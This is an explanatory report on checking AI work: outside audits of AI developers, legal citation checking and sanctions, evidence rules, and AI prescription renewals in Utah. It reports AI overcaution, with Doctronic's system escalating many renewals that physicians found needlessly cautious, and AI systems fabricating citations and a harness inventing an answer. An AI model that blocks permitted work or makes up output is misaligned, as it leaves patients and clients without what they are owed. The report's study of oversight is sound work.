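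Two reviews published a few weeks apart show how much the terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under the older terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the wider access:

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
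|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Because METR had greater access, it saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep confidential, so more was missing from its report. METR could still state its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

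Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which fits best. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. She notes that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Her objection applies less to refunds, which an auditor can check against a policy and a ledger.

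Critics also doubt that auditors with a desk at the company will stay independent. Chiodo told Krywko that they make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files are no more useful than none. That access seems to require some of the closeness he worries about. Both critics distrust the right to redact, although Anthropic's chief executive has ruled out removing a finding just because it is unfavourable.

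The funding of evaluators is another weak point. Anthropic's own criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that it has acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Under the IEEE's scheme, an evaluator whose budget comes from the developer would lack financial independence, however good its access.

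METR is more independent than evaluators paid by the companies they assess because it is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. It still accepts free access to models from the companies it assesses. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but METR can't do its work without that access.

### The White House accord

Outside auditing of AI developers is about to become more common in the United States. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, AI companies voluntarily committed to bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

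Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the commitment by hiring a demanding auditor with full access, or by hiring the firm that designed its controls, agreeing on a narrow scope and receiving a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work.

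Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her company would probably gain from such rules. But the gap she describes is real, and Anthropic, which buys assessments, also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Desai accepts that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers and wants the rules to match the risk.

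Farley and Lansang (2025), in the law journal article *AI Auditing*, propose that the government require audits modeled on financial auditing. Professional auditors would work under public oversight and follow established standards covering a system's data, model and deployment.

### What an audit of the model leaves out

Deployment matters most to the shop, but an audit of the developer covers little of it. METR's November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even with a perfect report on that subject, the shop would not know whether its agents read the right returns policy, whether the payment tool accepts the same request twice, or whether staff approve everything when they are tired.

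Diakopoulos distinguishes between audits of a model, of an application, and of how an organisation governs its AI. A sound model can still run in a faulty application. In the Magentic-One runs, the harness produced a made-up answer after the orchestrator crashed, and testing the model alone would not have found that. An application can also limit the damage from an unreliable model, as when a shop gives the model a low payment limit and checks the ledger.

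The shop should therefore treat a provider's audit as information about one component. The audit can help the shop choose a model and identify weaknesses to plant tests for, but it doesn't replace a trial of the whole system with the shop's own tools, policy and staff.

Investigating some failures will require evidence from both the shop and the model provider. If the agents start approving false claims the day after a model update, the shop has the complaints and the tool calls, but only the provider knows what changed in the model. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that deployers secure audit rights, access to incident records, and independent review. A shop should ask for these in its contract, because a provider has little reason to hand over its records after a failure. A small shop may not have the bargaining power to get them.

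### When an outside assessor is compulsory

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but in most cases the provider can do it. Certification is a separate matter and usually voluntary:

| Rule or scheme | Who assesses | What they assess | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider | Its own quality management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
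| EU AI Act: listed biometric uses | In general an outside body, or the provider if it has fully applied recognised EU standards | Quality management and technical documentation | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: AI in products that certain other EU laws regulate, such as lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, sometimes an outside body | The product, including its AI | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
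| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certification body | How an organisation manages its AI | Voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | An outside assessor | An AI agent and the controls around it | Voluntary |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the dates first set by the Act. Even after the new dates, a company will be able to sell an agent that ranks job applicants in the EU without having an outsider assess it. The company must document its own assessment and sign a declaration that the system conforms, and the authorities can inspect the documents later. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which fits the advice to test again after a change of model, though not every change will count as substantial.

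The shop's refund agents are probably not high-risk under the Act, since handling complaints about lamps is not among the listed uses. Any outside assurance would then be voluntary.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certifier examines, for example, who is responsible for the agents, how the shop assesses their risks and what it does after an incident. The certificate shows that the shop's management system meets the standard, but not how often the agents get refunds wrong or what share of errors the verifier catches.

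AIUC-1 is closer to what the shop needs because it covers agents specifically and includes technical tests. Desai reports that AIUC, the body behind it, has joined with the American accountants' institute to offer it together with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a service company's controls over areas such as security. The offering includes new tests every quarter, which is frequent for a certification. But a provider can replace a model several times a year, so the agents in use may differ from the ones the assessor last tested.

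A buyer should therefore read the report as well as the certificate, and check which model, tools and uses it covers and what it excludes. Suppose an assessor tested the refund agents in September with a $25 payment limit, and in November the shop moved them to a new model and raised the limit to $500. The September result would be poor evidence that the agents are safe to run in December.

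## Checking AI work in legal practice

A lawyer who signs a court filing written by AI has a duty to check it. Part of this is unusually easy because court decisions are public. A reviewer can look up whether a cited case exists and contains a quotation without relying on the AI, but deciding whether the case supports the argument takes judgment.

### Checking one citation

Suppose a model drafts a brief that cites "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The numbers refer to a decision that begins on page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and to a passage on pages 352–53. The brackets give the court, which is the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, and the year. A full check has six steps:

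| Step | What the reviewer does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the volume and page | A citation that leads to no case |
| 2 | Compares the name, court and year | A real citation under another case's name |
| 3 | Finds the quotation and its page | An altered quotation or a wrong page number |
| 4 | Reads the decision | A real case that does not support the point |
| 5 | Looks up what later courts did with it | A decision that is no longer good law |
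| 6 | Reads the whole argument with the client's interests in mind | A needless concession or a missing argument |

The example fails at step 2 because a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, begins on that page (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). A reviewer who checked only that the numbers led to a case would have accepted the citation.

Software can do much of the early work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the court-records database CourtListener. One tool compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find. A flagged case may be real but missing from the database, so a flag is a reason to look further. For step 5, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have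 overturned or weakened a decision. Commercial citators require a subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one.

Step 4 is harder to automate because the same case can support a claim in one dispute but not in another. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support depends on factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. Step 6 needs someone who knows the client. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client did not need to concede. Looking up the cases in such a brief would not reveal this, because they may all be real.

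### From Mata v. Avianca to late 2026

Lawyers' duty to check their filings is older than AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) became the best-known application of that duty to AI. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, lawyers for a man suing the airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

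Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for failing to correct the record as well as for the original mistake.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules are the basis for most states' rules of conduct, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It advises that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must check the citations and analysis and correct any errors.

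Regulators have since begun to write this duty into specific rules. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Other courts rely on the rules they already have. The federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia has no standing orders on AI, but the law firm Baker Botts tells lawyers there to expect sanctions if they cite nonexistent cases.

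Some penalties in 2026 went well beyond the fine in *Mata*:

- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.
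- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* gives the outcome in its title.
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

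A citation lookup would not have caught the invented testimony in New Mexico. Someone had to compare the filing with the trial record.

### What the count includes

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. His database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material that AI made up. Most of this material is fake citations, but it also includes invented quotations and exhibits. Charlotin leaves out accusations that no court accepted, though he includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

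The count therefore leaves out every fake that nobody noticed or no judge wrote about. It also over-represents the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October were American. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

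Looking up citations would miss some of these errors. Demir notes that when the database held 2,203 cases, 933 of them (42%) included a real authority cited for a point it did not support. Reviewers would have caught those errors only at step 4.

New cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he does not consider the total large. The trend is encouraging, but court decisions lag the filings they discuss, and the last quarter is incomplete.

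### Three lawyers and one brief

Adding reviewers does not guarantee that anyone checks the work. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* described a Delaware case in which three lawyers shared responsibility for a brief filed the year before. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in Delaware working with colleagues from elsewhere. The brief cited nonexistent authorities generated by AI, and the court discovered the false citations.

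Local counsel told the court that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The federal magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. The judge could have sanctioned all three, but did not sanction local counsel and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

That leniency seems fair, since the lawyer had little time and made no excuses. But he was also the last person who could have stopped the brief, and the short deadline made it hard for him to check it. He could have looked up the citations in minutes, but reading every case would have taken hours. A firm that wants a real final check has to set an earlier deadline for the draft and ask each reviewer to record which steps they completed. Otherwise each reviewer may sign on the assumption that someone else has read the cases.

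People can make the same assumption about a tool. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI product without confirming them. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

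### How often the tools are wrong

In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though the tools retrieved real legal documents before answering. Vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. The study's figures are the best known for such tools, but they are out of date because the products have since changed.

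Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of the default model in free ChatGPT, up to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures don't include citations to real cases that did not support the point they were cited for.

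If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one error at the GPT-4o rate and an 87% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Clustered errors would lower both figures. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each document took longer to check.

Demir tested whether newer models indicate when the right legal authority is missing. Each question showed a passage from a court decision that cited another case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model had to choose the holding from five options or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

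Six generative models wrongly chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 questions that did not contain the right one. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, had the lowest rate, at 30%. But Jev also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did contain the right holding, while every generative model did so less than 8% of the time. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious generative model, Jev avoided about 129 wrong citations but caused at least 660 unnecessary lookups. Five extra lookups for each wrong citation avoided may be worthwhile in a court filing, though Demir knows of no estimate of what a wrong citation costs.

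Accepting Gemini's answers only when a decision model agreed with them halved its wrong citations but sent more questions to a person. Demir ran the generative models at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

Agents that produce whole pieces of legal work face a stricter test. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes how Harvey scores such work under an "all-pass" standard. A draft that misses one requirement fails, though it can still be useful to a lawyer who spots the gap. In results from Vals AI (2026) on hidden tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.2%, ranking 40th of 44 models, and GPT-6.1 Terra came last with 1.7%. These scores show how badly a poor choice of model can do, not what the best agents achieve.

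AI can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and asked it to find errors in 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs with planted mistakes. It caught 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the original pagination.

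False alarms were a bigger problem. GPT-5's F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. A normal brief would have fewer, so an even smaller share of the flags would be correct. A newer model might do better, but a lawyer using a checker like this one would spend much of the time confirming correct citations.

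### Is the lawyer's signature enough?

There are good reasons to make the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for checking it. That lawyer can read the cases, knows what the client needs and could lose their licence. This also means the court knows whom to sanction and doesn't have to assess every AI product on the market.

The main objection to full rechecking is that it uses up most of the time AI saves. If AI saves eight hours on a brief with 30 citations, and reading each case takes 12 minutes, the reading alone takes six of those hours. Liu and colleagues document lawyers telling courts that they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations.

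A lawyer working without AI would have read most of those cases while finding them, which weakens this objection. If the eight hours include that reading, much of the time saved came from skipping work that the duty already required. The lawyer can also cut citations that the argument doesn't need, which shortens the brief and the time needed to check it.

Opinion 512 allows lighter checking for some tasks. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not always reread every contract in a large set. Sampling works less well for court filings, where a single fake citation can bring a sanction. If one of a filing's 30 citations is fake, checking ten at random will miss it two times out of three. A lawyer should therefore look up every citation, which software makes quick, and use the time saved to read the cases.

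A more serious problem is that a professional duty to check AI work does not make anyone better at it, and reviewers tend to defer to polished machine output. The duty also does not apply to people who represent themselves. They account for most of the known cases, and many cannot afford a legal database. When they don't check, judges and the other side's lawyers have to.

There is little evidence that sanctions deter careless filing. Liu and colleagues quote a court that found "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", and Charlotin mainly credits technology for the fall in 2026. Requiring filers to certify their citations, as Texas proposes, may remind them to check, but the court would still be relying on the filer's word. A report from an independent citation database, attached to each filing, would give the court evidence that the cited cases exist, though the lawyer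 would remain responsible for whether they support the argument.

### Proposed Rule 707

AI output can also reach a court as evidence. Suppose the shop sues a customer for fraud in federal court and wants to present an agent's conclusion that the photo of the broken lamp is a fake. If an expert witness relied on the agent, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require reliable methods. It is less clear that the rule applies if the witness is an employee who merely ran the agent and can't explain how it works.

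Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest draft. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that indicate a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

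The draft's explanatory note lists factors for judges to consider, many of which an auditor would also check. They include whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. This evidence matters more for an agent than for a human expert because nobody can cross-examine the agent at trial.

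Some public commenters saw no problem yet that needed a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026, the advisory committee chose not to advance the rule. In June, the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

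The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) gave a minimum of three years for the rule to take effect. By that estimate, it could not take effect before mid-2029, even if officials revive it. Until then, the shop would be wise to bring an expert.

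## Checking AI agents in healthcare

Anyone who checks an AI agent's decision to renew a prescription may not learn for months whether it was right. Doctors have the same problem with their own renewals. Legal citations are easier to check, since a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists.

Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for six years and asks an agent for another 90 days' supply. A verifier can immediately compare the dose with the pharmacy's record. But lisinopril can raise potassium and affect the kidneys, so the right answer may depend on a blood test she hasn't had. Her later health may not show whether the agent's decision was right, because an illness next year might never be linked to the renewal, and she could stay well by luck.

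Refusing the request can also harm the patient. If the agent holds the renewal and she runs out of pills, her blood pressure may rise and she could have a stroke. A false alarm at the online shop caused only a review and a short delay, but in medicine the break-even rule must also include the harm from delayed treatment.

Clinical guidelines sometimes conflict. A clinic blood pressure reading of 135/85 meets the British target for most adults under 80 (below 140/90) but misses the main American one (below 130/80). A verifier could therefore approve or reject the same renewal depending on which guideline it used.

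### A verifier built on clinical guidelines

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, present a verifier called GLEAN that compares each step of an agent's diagnosis with published guidelines. It does not convert a guideline into a list of separate rules. Instead, it gives a model the guideline's text and asks the same question about every step:

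1. Once the agent has reached a diagnosis, GLEAN retrieves up to three guidelines whose titles match it.
2. For each step, a judge model receives the patient's information so far, the agent's action and one guideline. It answers yes or no to whether the step is appropriate. Its instructions are to answer no if the step is premature, contradicts key facts or skips a required check. The score s is the probability the model assigns to "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together.
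3. GLEAN keeps the lowest and the average score across the guidelines.
4. It converts each score to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which are positive above 50% and negative below. It then adds them up, halving the weight for each step back in time.
5. A logistic regression, fitted to 100 past runs with known outcomes, turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.
6. If that probability is too uncertain, GLEAN adds another guideline for the diagnosis and two for rival diagnoses. A step that also fits a rival's guideline gets a lower score.

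Here are invented scores for an agent that diagnosed diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall, checked against one guideline:

| Step | Score | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1/8 | 0.17 |
| Physical examination | 0.3 | −0.85 | 1/4 | −0.21 |
| Blood tests | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| CT scan | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 |

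The total S is 2.58. The regression computes the confidence as 1/(1 + e^−(wS + b)), which is 83% with w = 0.8 and b = −0.5 (also invented). The examination did not fit the diagnosis, but it hardly affects the result because the scan came later and counts four times as much. Zhang and colleagues discount early steps because the agent has little information then. A doctor might still want to know why the examination didn't fit, and GLEAN can show the drop in confidence at that step.

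They tested GLEAN on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, with agents built on two small Qwen models. The patients had diverticulitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis. For each model they used 2,000 runs, half with a wrong diagnosis. The judge was the same model as the agent. These are the AUROC scores for the larger model:

| Verifier | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
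|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among 16 runs | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| One overall rating, with a guideline | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra checks | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

A verifier that the researchers trained on the same 100 labelled runs, without guidelines, scored between 0.71 and 0.83.

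Most of the gain came from the guidelines and from rating each step. With the smaller model, a judge given only the case and the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.65. Adding the agent's steps raised this to 0.69, adding a guideline raised it to 0.79, and rating the steps separately raised it to 0.85. The regression barely changed the AUROC but cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.04. Replacing the full guideline with a short abstract lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

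A stronger judge made much less difference. When the larger model checked the smaller one's diagnoses, the AUROC rose only from 0.914 to 0.920, and the calibration error grew from 0.04 to 0.12. A hospital that changed its agent would therefore need to refit the regression.

GLEAN treats disagreement between guidelines as a warning. With the larger model, the lowest of the three ratings gave an AUROC of 0.94 on its own, compared with 0.90 for the average. But the method doesn't show which guideline is right.

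GLEAN could also help an agent choose among several attempts. The larger model's diagnoses were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when GLEAN chose the best of 16 attempts, and to 70% when the choice was based on agreement among the attempts.

Even with the extra checks, the half of the larger model's diagnoses to which GLEAN gave the highest confidence had an error rate of 11%. The confidence figures also depend on how often the agent errs. In the test, half the runs used to fit the regression were wrong. If a hospital used a regression fitted to such runs, but its agent was right 90% of the time, a stated confidence of 50% would mean about a 90% chance that the diagnosis was correct.

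The larger obstacle is getting labelled runs. The hospital records already contained a diagnosis to compare with the agent's, but 100 reliable labels for the lisinopril renewal might take a year to collect.

### Which software regulators review

In the United States, the first question is whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, updated its reading of that law in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document. Summaries by the law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and by CITI Program, a training provider, describe four conditions for exclusion:

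- The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
- It supports the clinician's decision and does not drive it.
- It lets the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation.

A tool that advised the woman's doctor to renew lisinopril, and explained why, could meet all four. An agent that sent the renewal to the pharmacy on its own would seem to fail the third, because no clinician would make the decision. CITI Program also notes that decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device.

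The exclusion relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. This is difficult, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistan trial. The new guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that offers only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees only one option has less to compare it with. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the guidance.

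The FDA has not settled what it will require of AI agents. The nearest it has come is a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), which it published on 18 August to seek views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA proposes to sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents device makers among others, supports the approach and notes that generative AI devices range from information tools to systems that can initiate clinical orders.

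The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, and an agent that prescribes is arguably both a doctor and a product.

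The EU requires outside assessment more often. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. For these classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The regulation has no general exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. The tool that advises the woman's doctor could therefore be sold in the United States without FDA review, but would probably need a certificate in the EU.

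In the EU, a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management and technical documentation, including the clinical evidence, then audits the manufacturer at least once a year. It relies mostly on evidence from the manufacturer, which also pays its fees. The evidence therefore gets a second review, but the agent isn't necessarily tested independently. A certificate wouldn't let an agent prescribe, since national law decides who may do that.

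### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for state residents. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but a Utah programme can waive state rules for a limited test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

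The system, which consists of several agents, can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The woman on lisinopril would first prove her identity and upload a photo of her pill bottle. The system would check her prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It would then ask whether the drug was working and ask about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fitted the guidelines, it would approve the renewal.

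The photo and the database are evidence from outside the AI. Most of the other information comes from the patient, who may not remember a test result or know that a new symptom matters. Such gaps are important because the roughly 190 approved drugs include lisinopril, blood thinners and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the state's medical licensing board, lists improved health-record requirements among the changes to the trial.

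The signed agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts differ from the signed text, which defines the first threshold by number of patients and requires full review in the second phase. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers may have changed.

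The system must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. It also does so if Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and an LLM judge reviews every conversation. If the system can't match the patient to the prescription, it offers only an email address for technical support, which isn't enough help for a patient who has nearly run out of pills.

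The agreement does not require insurance or name an insurer. Doctronic officials say the company has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). Under the agreement, patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices that approved the trial.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the trial in April. The board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, according to News From The States. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains. That answers the objection for the first phase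 but not for the third. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly warned that human review would become episodic.

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. By October, Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

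### What physicians changed

The first phase doubles as a field study of clinicians checking an AI's work. Doctronic's physicians reviewed every decision, and a second physician looked at renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare gives the results for the first five months as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| AI's decision | Physicians' response | Requests |
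|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First asked for more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved on the information available | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Physician agreed | 193 |
| | Physician found the AI too cautious | 87 |

The last two rows assume that the published rates apply to all escalations. If so, physicians corrected the AI for being too cautious more often than they objected to a renewal. So physician review may have helped patients get their drugs as much as it protected them from bad renewals. Doctronic says it can tune the system to escalate less, but that could also let more bad renewals through, so the company would need to retest it.

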